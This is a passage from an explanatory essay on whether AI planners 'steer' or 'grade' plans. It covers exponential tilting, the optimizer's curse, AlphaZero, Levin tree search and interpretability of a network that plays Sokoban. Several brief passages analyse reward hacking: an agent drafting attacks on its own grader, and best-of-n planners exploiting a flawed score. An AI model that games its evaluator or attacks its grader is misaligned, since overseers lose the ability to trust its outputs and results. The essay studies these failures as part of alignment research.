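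Another reader, who thought the two labels hid differences of degree, listed features that could make a planner safer, such as searching near its starting point, using a generator whose proposals already tend to work, or having a world model that is good at predicting its own lapses. A designer can combine these in any proportions. Turner agreed that people should argue more about mechanisms and less about words, but he still saw two natural kinds of agent. He wrote that a grader-optimizer is trying to get high evaluations, while a values-executor comes across plans it evaluates highly as a side effect of its thinking.

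### What stayed unsettled

By the end, Turner conceded that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the line falls, which was why he kept giving examples, and that none of his attempted definitions satisfied him. Shah conceded that the generator depends on training, that an agent aiming at its evaluator's future output is worse than one aiming at diamonds, and that a grader poses less risk to an agent that considers only the kinds of plan the grader has evaluated before.

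Turner thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about how hard each kind of agent would be to build and to point in the right direction. He drew up an estimate of both men's views, so the entries for Shah are his guesses:

| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Get the intended motivation into a grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get the intended motivation into a values-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
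| Get good results from that grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get good results from that values-executor | Hard | Hard |

Turner also believed that the two now agreed that the sketch was not a grader-optimizer and that approval-directed agents were. Shah said they did not agree, because he had no coherent concept that would classify the two that way. The nearest was his idea of a complicit grader, but whether approval-directed agents fit it depended on further details. He was willing to argue about whether approval-directed agents would fail for a particular reason, but that argument did not require the label "grader-optimizer". In another reply, Turner wrote that if Shah did count the sketch as a grader-optimizer, that kind of grader-optimizer was not obviously doomed.

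## Can any plan generator be redescribed as a grader?

Shah and Turner were arguing about one program, but a mathematical result raises the same doubt about nearly every generator. Given a neutral generator and a score, one can build a generator that drafts high-scoring plans more often without grading any finished plan. One can also start with a generator that values already steer and find a score that would make a neutral generator draft the same plans at the same rates. This is the best argument for suspecting that shard theory only renames evaluation.

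### Tilting a generator by a score

A generator's base distribution, p, is the set of probabilities it would give to plans before a value influences it. Suppose Ruth first chooses between the train to the coast and the bus into town. At the coast she can visit the castle or the harbour, and in town the museum or the cinema. Without her concern for her friend's knee, she would be equally likely to choose either option at each step, so each outing has a base probability of 25%. Her concern gives each outing a score, R.

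Exponential tilting multiplies each plan's base probability by the exponential of its score, then rescales the results to sum to one:

q(plan) = p(plan) × exp(R(plan)) / Z

Here q is the tilted distribution, and Z, the sum of all the products, is used for rescaling. For Ruth's outings, Z is 3.46.

| Outing | Base probability | Score | Exponential of score | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
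| Castle | 25% | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Harbour | 25% | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| Museum | 25% | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| Cinema | 25% | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |

The harbour, her best plan, rises from 25% to 53%, and the train from 50% to 61%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every outing would not change the probabilities.

Shard theory's gentlest kind of steering already has this form. Ruth's concern added 1 to the harbour's logit and subtracted 1 from the castle's, in effect scoring each as a possible next thought. Her love of medieval history then added its own score for the castle. Shards that add numbers to logits are, at that step, graders whose scores the mind sums.

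### Why tilting is the best compromise

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(q‖p) = the sum over all plans of q(plan) × log(q(plan) / p(plan))

The logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same and grows as q puts more probability on plans that are unlikely under p.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses KL divergence to penalize control. In its simplest example, a controller can bias a fair coin. The penalty is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, plus the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. Leaving the coin fair gives an average total penalty of 0.50, and making it always land tails gives 0.69, all from the bias. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when the coin lands heads 27% of the time. This is exactly the fair coin exponentially tilted by a score of −1 for heads.

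Developers make the same trade when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, a common recipe maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible model under this recipe is the original one tilted by the reward divided by β. With β at 1, the proof rests on one identity, which holds for any distribution q:

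average score under q − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖tilted p)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when q is the tilted distribution, so no other distribution does as well. For Ruth, the tilted distribution has an average score of 1.46 and a KL divergence of 0.22, a difference of 1.24. The difference is 1.00 for her base distribution and 0.61 for always choosing the harbour. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an AI agent's whole course of action.

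Without the penalty, the best generator would put all its probability on the highest-scoring plan, or split it among plans tied for first. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A small β nearly produces it. At β = 0.1, Ruth would draft the harbour 99.99% of the time. The same formula therefore describes both a generator that leans slightly towards gentle outings and a planner that almost always picks the top-rated one.

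### Working back from a generator to a score

To reverse the procedure, take a steered generator's distribution q, choose a base distribution p, and set

R(plan) = log(q(plan) / p(plan)) + any constant

Tilting p by this score gives back q. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the same correspondence for language models, provided that q and p give positive probability to the same outputs.

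Ruth's concern made her twice as likely to take the step-free option as the alternative at each of five choices. Nothing scored the whole day, but the formula can still give it a score. With a base distribution in which both options are equally likely, each step-free choice adds 0.69 points, the natural logarithm of 2. If Ruth had no preference between the options and her distribution over plans were tilted by this score, she would draft every possible day exactly as often as she does with the concern.

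The same algebra applies to Turner's reply to Shah, which relied on a diamond agent that rarely thinks of attacking its own grader. Suppose the agent drafts such an attack once in a million plans. A critic can get almost the same probabilities from a generator that drafts the attack once in a hundred plans and a grader that scores it 9.2 points below the rest. The low score then accounts for much of the rarity that Turner attributed to the generator.

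In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this algebra into a working grader. They compared language models trained with reinforcement learning to earlier versions of themselves. At every token (a word or part of a word), they computed the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The trained model attempted each task eight times, and they kept the attempt with the best combined log ratio. Averaged over four sets of tool-use tasks, such as online shopping and customer service, this raised one model's success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% and another's from 54.7% to 62.1%, compared with picking an attempt at random. A perfect picker would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%. The log ratio also beat several reward models, which are networks that others had trained to judge AI output.

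So the reconstructed score can be good enough to grade with. But these models were trained on rewards, so it is less surprising that comparing them before and after training recovers something like a reward. The calculation also requires both networks, so it does not show that the trained network computes the score by itself.

### Steering one step at a time

Ruth drafts her day in steps, and her first choice is only between a train and a bus. To match the tilted distribution, she has to favour the train before she has settled on any outing. The quantity that tells her by how much is h, the average exponential of the final score if she carried on from a given point using her base distribution. At the coast, h is the average of 1 and 7.39, or 4.19. In town it is 2.72, and at the start it is 3.46, the same as Z. As long as each step has a certain result, the tilted generator follows the rule

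q(next | state) = p(next | state) × h(next state) / h(state)

The train's probability is 0.5 × 4.19 / 3.46, or 61%. Once Ruth is at the coast, the harbour's probability is 0.5 × 7.39 / 4.19, or 88%. Multiplying the two gives the 53% in the table. For a plan of any length, the intermediate values of h cancel when the steps are multiplied together, leaving the exponential of the plan's score, divided by Z.

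The outings average 1 point whether Ruth takes the train or the bus, so the average score gives her no reason to prefer either. Tilting favours the train because she can lean towards the harbour later, so a place with one very good option and one poor one is worth more than a place with two middling ones. If she ignored the knee until she reached the coast, she would draft the harbour only 44% of the time. An exactly tilted generator therefore behaves as if it forecast the final grade at every step, taking its own later steering into account.

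Researchers in several fields have arrived at h under different names. Todorov calls it "desirability". *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes it as a message passed backwards from the end of a task, giving the probability that the remaining steps turn out optimal. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses "twist functions" for the same purpose in text generation. Their exact values can't be computed, because that would mean summing over every possible continuation, so the paper trains approximations.

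*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the nudge at each token, measured as a log ratio, equals the change in a running estimate of reward. For Ruth, the train has a log ratio of 0.19, the rise in log h between home and the coast, and the harbour then adds 0.57. This resembles Foster's suggestion that an idea that seems better than expected strengthens the thoughts that led to it, but Foster was describing learning, and h is fixed here.

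The stepwise rule fails when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a coin toss at the coast, which Ruth can't influence, decides between the castle and the harbour. Tilting whole outcomes would still send her to the coast 61% of the time, as if she could bias the coin. Levine points out that this makes an agent take reckless risks, and he fixes it by holding the world's probabilities constant and changing only the agent's choices. Ruth then takes the train 50% of the time again. Oh and colleagues prove that in such settings the log ratio measures how much better an action is than the agent's average action in that situation. The reward itself can't be recovered from the two models' probabilities alone.

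### The score depends on the base distribution

The backward step requires choosing a base distribution p, and different choices give different scores for the same behaviour. The table below computes Ruth's scores from her tilted probabilities under three choices of p, with the constant set so that the castle always scores 0.

| Outing | Ruth's drafts | Score if the base treats all four alike | Score if the base has the harbour at 70%, others at 10% | Score if the base is Ruth's own drafts |
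|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harbour | 53% | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Museum | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cinema | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the middle choice of base, Ruth's favourite outings are the museum and the cinema, and the harbour, which she drafts most often, scores barely higher than the castle. With the last choice, she has no preferences at all. Levine notes that one can always start from a uniform base and move the remaining differences into the reward, but this mixes up what a person values with what happens to occur to them. For example, if a uniform base included an aquarium Ruth has never heard of, she would rate it at minus infinity.

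Language models at least have a natural candidate for p, the model before reinforcement learning, but the choice still matters in practice. In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzle game Sokoban and used the log ratio to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The pick succeeded every time when the reference was the model's true starting point, but beat a random pick by only 4.1 percentage points when the reference was a related but earlier model. A person has no saved earlier version, so theorists largely have to invent the base distribution of a human mind.

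Fixing p determines the scores of whole plans up to a constant, but not how to divide each score among the steps. One could give Ruth three points for boarding the train and take three off both outings at the coast, and she would draft the same plans. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards that fit one policy in this way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing an agent act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant.

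Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop Cao and colleagues' assumption that the rule turning rewards into behaviour is known. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, the rule that converts a reward into actions, and prove that any reward fits any policy if the planner can be chosen freely. One such split pairs a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. Another pairs the negative of that reward with a planner that seeks the lowest reward. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, since these odd splits are among the simplest. If the same behaviour fits both a reward and its opposite, the existence of a score that fits is weak evidence about what an agent values.

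A score that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't make the agent a grader-optimizer either. Suppose a bizarre plan has a base probability of one in a trillion, and the steered Ruth drafts it once in a hundred million times. With the constant set to zero, its reconstructed score is 9.2, against 0.76 for the harbour. By the critic's measure it is by far her best plan, yet she will almost certainly never draft it. Its score is high because steering made it 10,000 times more likely, but it is still very unlikely, and she isn't searching for the plan with the highest score.

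### Equal outputs, unequal work

Two planners can produce the same plans with the same probabilities through very different processes. Ruth could draft whole days from her neutral base distribution and grade each one, keeping it with a probability that halves for every choice involving stairs and starting again if she rejects it. The days she kept would have the same distribution as if she had steered at each choice. Korbak and colleagues list a simple version of this method, discarding unacceptable text and trying again, as one way to approximate a tilted language model.

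With five choices, the grading Ruth needs about four drafts on average for each day she keeps. With twenty she needs about 315, and with a hundred about three trillion. The steering Ruth needs one in each case. Zhao and colleagues use an intermediate method that develops several partial texts at once, copying the promising ones and dropping others according to estimates of h.

Steering a generator can take more computation than grading its output. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) studies how hard it is to make a generator that writes one symbol at a time produce text that meets a condition, while otherwise keeping the generator's own probabilities. The paper constructs a generator that first writes a random string of zeros and ones, which represents a guess at a logic puzzle. If the guess solves the puzzle, the generator stops; otherwise it writes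 one more symbol. If the text must have the shorter length, a grader only has to measure it. To steer exactly towards that length, the generator would need the total probability of all texts that have it. Computing this amounts to counting the puzzle's solutions, a problem with no known efficient method in general.

This is a worst case, and Pachet and Roy note that exact steering is easy when a short summary of the past is enough to predict what comes next. Most practical systems only approximate exact steering, so they draft plans with somewhat different probabilities from the exact tilt. The critic can still redescribe the approximate generator as an exact tilt by some other score, but that score may not be the one the designer had in mind.

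A steered generator also doesn't have to compute h. Ruth's five choices are independent, so the future cancels out of the stepwise rule, and a fixed habit of preferring the step-free option is enough. Similarly, someone could bend Todorov's coin until it happened to land heads 27% of the time, and it would match his optimal controller exactly with no forecast, score or cost inside it.

A base probability of zero also limits the critic's argument. Zero times any exponential is zero, so no score can make a plan possible if the base generator can never produce it. Todorov builds this into his framework partly to stop an agent from jumping straight to its goal by impossible moves. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. A plan with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a score about 46 points above the rest to become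 as likely as all of them together. A separate grader has the same limit, but a person who hands Ruth a guidebook changes p itself, which grading her old plans cannot do.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing a system that processes information, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply to AI:

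- The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. For a cash register this is arithmetic, which explains why the order of the items doesn't change the bill.
- The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that produce the solution. Two registers might both add correctly, one working in decimal and the other in binary.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears or a chip.

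*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats Marr's computational level as the mapping from inputs to outputs. On that reading, the tilting result is entirely computational, since it shows that a steered generator and a neutral generator with a score can have the same mapping from situations to probabilities of plans. Shard theory's claim that values act while a plan is still forming belongs to the algorithmic level, as does the claim that a mind drafts plans and then scores them. Writing a generator as a tilt implies neither claim. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that a symbolic description of human thought can be useful at the computational level even if the mind uses other kinds of procedures.

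Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence in the opposite direction from the critic of shard theory. They call describing KL-penalized training as reward maximization "just a redescription", and prefer to think of a generator approaching a target distribution. They prefer this view because maximizing reward without the penalty makes the model's output degenerate, while some methods that match a target without maximizing reward work well. The equivalence alone can't show whether they are right, because that depends on how the training methods behave.

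So the critic is right that steering and grading need not differ in their results, but wrong to conclude that they can't differ as mechanisms. Shard theorists, in turn, have to accept that two planners that give every plan the same probability in every situation will draft disastrous plans equally often, however differently they work. Steering can make an agent's plans safer only if it changes those probabilities in practice, for instance because learning gives a steered generator different errors from those of a grader, or because a grader with time to spare examines many more drafts. Researchers can't establish that an agent steers rather than grades from its plans alone. They have to look inside the planner or interfere with its parts.

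## What would make the difference real inside a machine?

An engineer who can read a planner's program and replace its parts can check four things:

- Does information about the value act before a plan is complete, or only on finished plans?
- Is there a separate score that the engineer could replace while the candidates stayed the same?
- If the engineer changes the value, do the drafts change, or only the choice among them?
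- Does drawing more candidates make the planner overrate the one it picks?

Suppose Ruth's next visitor loves climbing towers. If Ruth plans by grading, she considers the same four outings as before and now picks the castle, but if she plans by steering, she thinks of different outings. A program can also show both patterns. Turner's sketch scores only whole drafts, yet replacing its scoring function would also change the later drafts.

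### Scoring finished plans

Exhaustive search lists every possible plan, scores each one and picks the one with the highest score. It suits only small problems, such as Ruth's five choices between an option with stairs and one without, which make 32 possible days. The list is the same whatever she values. If all 32 days were equally good and her scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, she would overrate the winner by about 2.1 on average. If she overrates a poor day enough to rank it first, she will certainly choose it.

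Best-of-n draws n plans from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score, so a plan's score matters only if the generator produces that plan. If the generator drafts the overrated day once in 10,000 tries on average, that day has a 1% chance of appearing among 100 drafts and a 63% chance among 10,000.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-n when a learned score stands in for a response's true quality. They prove that, under common conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In the case that worries them, it rises and then falls while the score keeps rising. They also study a softer rule that picks one of the n responses at random, weighting each by the exponential of λ times its score. At λ = 0 the score has no effect, and as λ grows the rule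 approaches best-of-n. A designer can therefore change how strictly a planner follows its score without changing the number of drafts.

### Scoring plans in progress

A planner can also score partial plans and spend its effort on the promising ones. The classic example is the algorithm A* (pronounced "A star"). When planning a route, for example, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, called a heuristic, and always extends the partial route with the lowest total. The heuristic might be the straight-line distance to the destination. It is a separate part that an engineer could replace, but replacing it would change which routes the program drafts.

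Scoring options early does not by itself protect a planner from errors in the scores. Suppose a plan has five steps, with ten equally good options at each, and every option's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that drafts 50 complete plans at random and keeps the highest-scoring one will overrate it by about 5.0 on average. A planner that scores the ten options at each step and takes the best each time also scores 50 things, but it overrates its plan by about 7.7, because it ends up with the highest-scoring of all 100,000 possible plans. Early scoring makes a search more efficient at finding high-scoring plans, including those that score high only because of errors.

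### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combines a generator with a value estimate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single neural network that takes in a position and produces both a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a forecast of the game's result. To choose a move, the program simulates possible continuations, 800 of them per move during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation of this kind into four phases:

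1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already considered until it reaches a new position.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to its tree of possibilities, along with the policy's probabilities for the next moves.
3. Evaluation: the network forecasts the result from there.
4. Backup: the program uses the forecast to update the average for every move along the path.

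In the selection phase, the program takes the move with the highest total:

total(move) = Q(move) + c × π(move) × √N / (1 + n(move))

Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried the move, and π is the probability that the policy gives the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves to which the policy gives a high probability and for moves that the program has rarely tried.

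For example, suppose c is 1, the policy gives a capture 90% and a quiet move 10%, and the forecasts are 0.5 for the capture and 0.6 for the quiet move. After nine simulations of the capture and one of the quiet move, the capture's total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.16 / 10 = 0.78, and the quiet move's is 0.6 + 0.1 × 3.16 / 2 = 0.76. The program simulates the capture twice more and then simulates the quiet move.

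Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the split of simulations among the moves tracks the solution to a trade-off like the one behind exponential tilting, with the average forecast as the score and the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. According to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the solution is essentially the split at which every move has the same total. The penalty for moving away from the policy shrinks as the number of simulations grows. For the two moves above, with their forecasts held fixed, the solution is:

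| Simulations | Share for the quiet move |
|---|---|
| 0 (policy alone) | 10% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

AlphaZero mostly plays the moves its generator proposes when it has little time to search, and mostly plays the moves its value estimate rates highest when it has a lot. The same program moves from one kind of planning towards the other as its search time increases.

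If an engineer replaced AlphaZero's value estimate and kept the old policy, the program would explore different lines of play, but the policy would still propose the same moves. Similarly, Turner's businessman could adopt the activist's standards for a day but would not have the activist's ideas. Further training would bring the policy into line with the new value estimate, because AlphaZero adjusts its policy to match the results of its own searches. Evaluations made during one search therefore shape the moves the policy proposes in later searches.

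AlphaZero limits how far its search exploits errors in the forecasts by averaging the forecasts along each line of play. Traditional chess programs instead assume that each side will choose its best-looking move. Silver and colleagues note that the traditional method carries the biggest errors back to the current position, while errors tend to cancel in an average. The optimizer's curse inflates the highest of 100 forecasts by about 2.5, but an average of 100 forecasts with the same errors is typically off by only 0.1. Averaging gives only partial protection, because the program gives more simulations to moves with high forecasts.

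The policy also keeps the search closer to the behaviour the system was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned world model instead of the rules of the game. The researchers trained agents on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout, then compared the learned model's predictions of future reward with the actual reward. The model was less accurate for behaviour that differed more from the behaviour that had produced its training data. This limits what planning can achieve, but the policy reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. A generator can therefore reduce the damage from a flawed evaluator even if it does not contain a better one.

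### Planning without a value estimate

Levin tree search uses a policy to guide the search and has no value estimate. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) defines the cost of a partial plan as its depth (the number of steps plus one) divided by the probability that the policy gives it. The program always extends the partial plan with the lowest cost, so it extends one at depth 4 with a probability of 20% (cost 20) before one at depth 2 with a probability of 5% (cost 40). If it ranked plans by probability alone, it could follow an endless chain with a probability of 50% and never try an alternative at 25%. If a solution exists at depth 10 and the policy gives it a probability of 1%, the program finds a solution within 1,000 extensions.

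The only judgment during the search is a test of whether the problem is solved. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first trained a policy with rewards for boxes on targets and for solved levels, and then used this policy in different ways:

| Method | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| One plan drawn from the policy | 669 |
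| Up to 200 plans drawn from the policy | 881 |
| Levin tree search with the policy | 1,000 |
| Levin tree search with all moves equally likely (limited to 100,000 extensions per level) | 88 |

LAMA, a planner that scores partial plans with a heuristic and has no learned policy, also solved all 1,000 levels. Levin tree search needed fewer extensions than LAMA on most levels but many more on a few hard ones. This is probably because its policy had learned from only the easiest 65% of levels, so it gave the right moves in the hard ones very low probabilities. Mixing 1% of random choice into the policy cut the total number of extensions by about a quarter. A generator that gives good moves very low probabilities therefore slows even a thorough search.

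A Sokoban level is either solved or not, so a longer search can't turn up a plan that only looks like a solution. If the test could pass false solutions, Levin tree search would still stop at the first plan that passed, so it wouldn't reach more convincing false solutions further on. The danger would then depend on whether the policy led the search to a real solution or a false one first.

Adding an evaluator to this search takes one extra term. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) combined a policy with a heuristic. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) explains that their program ranks partial plans by (d + h) / p, where d is the depth, h is the heuristic's estimate of what remains and p is the policy's probability. Removing h gives Levin tree search, and removing p gives A*. Orseau and Lelis found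 that the combination compared well with both in three kinds of puzzle.

The simplest planner draws one plan from the policy and carries it out, which is how the policy solved 669 Sokoban levels on its own. It has no score to replace, so a developer who wanted it to pursue something else would have to retrain it or alter its internal workings. It doesn't compare plans, so the optimizer's curse can't arise when it plans, although it may have learned to draft bad plans. *On Goal-Models* (2026) similarly proposes thinking of goals as models of how an agent wants the world to be, instead of as functions that score outcomes. The essay calls the idea inchoate.

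### Byrnes's model of the brain

Byrnes proposes a model of the human brain, which he does not present as settled neuroscience, in which a generator and evaluators are separate but work together on every thought. A thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces one thought at a time. Hundreds or thousands of thought assessors then each predict one thing from it, such as a sweet taste or a release of the stress hormone cortisol. Largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with information about pain and hunger into an overall judgment called valence. A thought with positive valence grows stronger, lasts and can lead to further thoughts or to action. The brain drops a thought with negative valence, and the generator produces another.

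Someone might think of going to the gym and then of going to a café instead. Byrnes argues that the brain can't hold both thoughts at once, because they use overlapping sets of neurons, so it compares them by thinking of one and then the other. The thought of the café replaces the thought of the gym only if it seems better. Neither thought is a finished plan, and the evaluation helps determine what the person thinks of next.

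In Byrnes's example of a change in value, someone who normally loves a certain cake has to order one for next week while feeling nauseous. The thought of phoning the bakery now seems unpleasant, even though the person knows the nausea will pass. The generator's knowledge of cakes and bakeries hasn't changed, but the person is more likely to drop thoughts that lead towards eating, and so drafts different plans. Over a lifetime, the generator also learns to produce thoughts with higher valence. A change in values can therefore alter the drafts immediately, through evaluation, and more slowly, through learning.

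A brain of this kind could overrate some of its thoughts. One reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake should excite the assessors more than looking up a cash machine on the way to buying eggs, although the errand is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes replied that signals in the cortex distinguish fantasies from workable plans, and that the assessors learn early in life which of the two better predicts good things. Biting into the cake tests the assessors' prediction and corrects them if they were wrong, but they get no such correction from a plan the person never tries.

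Shard theorists and Byrnes agree that values act on unfinished thoughts. In Byrnes's model, however, values act largely through parts of the brain that evaluate those thoughts and are separate from the generator. If he is right, "values steer planning" and "values grade plans" both describe the brain correctly.

### Demski's selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes an earlier version of the distinction. A selection process can try out any of its options, get feedback on each and keep the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tests candidate solutions and moves towards better ones. A control process, like a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world. It can't try the other paths, so every adjustment affects the outcome, and it doesn't have to contain an explicit statement of its target.

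The difference between the two is a matter of degree that depends on how hard it is to test an option. If testing takes no effort, a process can check every option and take the best, as exhaustive search does, but if testing is impossibly hard, it has to produce a single good option, as a policy that drafts one plan does. Demski was responding to a definition that counted a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. That definition excludes a powerful controller that does no searching, and Demski thought such a system could still be dangerous.

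Selection and control also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses moves by searching. A good search contains something like a controller, because each evaluation uses computing time and the program has to choose well what to evaluate next. AlphaZero's policy guides that choice, so even a planner built around grading needs some steering to be efficient.

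Demski considered several sharper definitions, such as ones based on whether the process gets perfect feedback or whether only its final output matters, and found counterexamples to each. He came to suspect that the terms might be better for classifying ways of analysing a system than for classifying systems, and said he was probably still somewhat confused. The four checks on a planner avoid part of this trouble because they concern particular parts of a program, though they don't divide planners cleanly either.

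### Which differences matter for errors

| Design | Value acts before the draft is complete | Separate score to replace | New value changes the drafts | More candidates, more overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | No | Yes | No | Already compares them all |
| Best-of-n | Only through the generator's training | Yes | No | Yes |
| A* | Yes | Yes | At once | Yes, if the heuristic has errors |
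| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Partly at once, more after training | Yes, but averaging reduces it |
| Byrnes's brain | Yes | Yes | Partly at once, more after learning | Yes, but experience corrects it |
| Levin tree search | Only through the policy | Only the test for success | Only after retraining | Only if plans can fool the test |
| Single draft | Only through the policy | No | Only after retraining | No comparison |

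The designs differ by degree, and their order would be different in each column. Shard theory's claim about planning mostly concerns when the value acts and whether it changes the drafts. How badly a planner exploits its own errors depends more on how many candidates it compares, how strictly it picks the top-scoring one, and how often its generator drafts plans that the score overrates.

The number of drafts and the chance per draft can make up for one another. A planner that makes 100 drafts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the overrated plan, is about as likely to draft it as a planner that makes one draft with a chance of one in 10,000. But the chance can become much larger if a steering value contains the same mistake as the score. Suppose the mistake adds 2 to the logit of the next thought at each of the five steps that lead to the overrated plan. The plan's probability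 could then rise from one in a million to about 2%, even without final grading.

Whether the score is separate also affects how developers can fix mistakes. They can replace a faulty grader in a best-of-n planner, but they have to retrain a policy that has learned the same mistake. The parts of a trained network aren't labelled, so researchers must first find out whether it has a separate score.

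Errors also last longer when nothing outside the planner corrects them. AlphaZero's search favours moves with high forecasts, but its training adjusts those forecasts to match the results of games, so the forecast for an overrated position falls once the program keeps losing from it. Evaluation-child has no such correction, because he wants only a high mark and a bad result in the world does not lower it.

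## What do networks that have learned to plan do?

Programmers wrote the search procedures of AlphaZero and Levin tree search, so anyone can see in the code where a score acts. Some networks have learned to plan without a hand-written search procedure. To find out how these networks plan, researchers read their activations (the numbers that pass between a network's parts as it runs) and change some of them to see whether the behaviour changes. The network they understand best plays Sokoban.

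### Routes inside a Sokoban player

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. The network has no search algorithm and no separate world model. It learned by trial and reward to choose each move from a picture of the board, so from the outside it resembles a planner that carries out a single draft. But it runs its three layers three times before every move, in rounds called ticks, and it solves more levels if it has to wait a few turns before its first move. This suggested that it uses the time to plan.

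In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations whose weights researchers fit to predict one fact. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square and from which side. Both predicted far better from the network's activations than from the board itself.

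Plotted on the board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first drafts a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait five moves before acting, its drafts predicted its later actions more accurately.

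A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the drafts. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the way to go. The player walked the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered. For routes along which the player pushes a box, the figure was 56 to 81%. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in about 30% of levels for walking and 4 to 32% for pushing.

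Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds these routes. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. When the researchers erased what those channels carried over from one move to the next, the solve rate dropped by 58%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11%, and erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41%.

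The network builds a route in four overlapping steps:

1. Its weights switch on a few squares of route next to each box and each target.
2. At each tick, other weights copy the activation one square further along, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls add negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these back along it, and this weakens the route square by square.
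4. Where two routes compete for the same square, each weakens the other, and the stronger soon silences the weaker.

One of their levels shows the third step. Working back from a target, the network reaches a junction and goes straight up, because straight routes spread more strongly. The route then turns right and hits a wall. The negative number at the wall travels back and weakens the route at the junction until the other branch takes over and meets the route growing from the box. When the researchers made the number at the wall positive, the network kept its first route and continued it through the wall.

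The researchers found the same structures in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. But all five networks share a design whose grids match the squares of the board, which makes routes unusually easy to store and to find. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also don't know what makes the network switch from one box to another.

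### Does weakening a route count as grading it?

Taufeeque and colleagues think the numbers in the route channels work somewhat like a value function, a forecast of future reward. Targets raise these numbers, obstacles lower them, and the network uses them to choose between routes.

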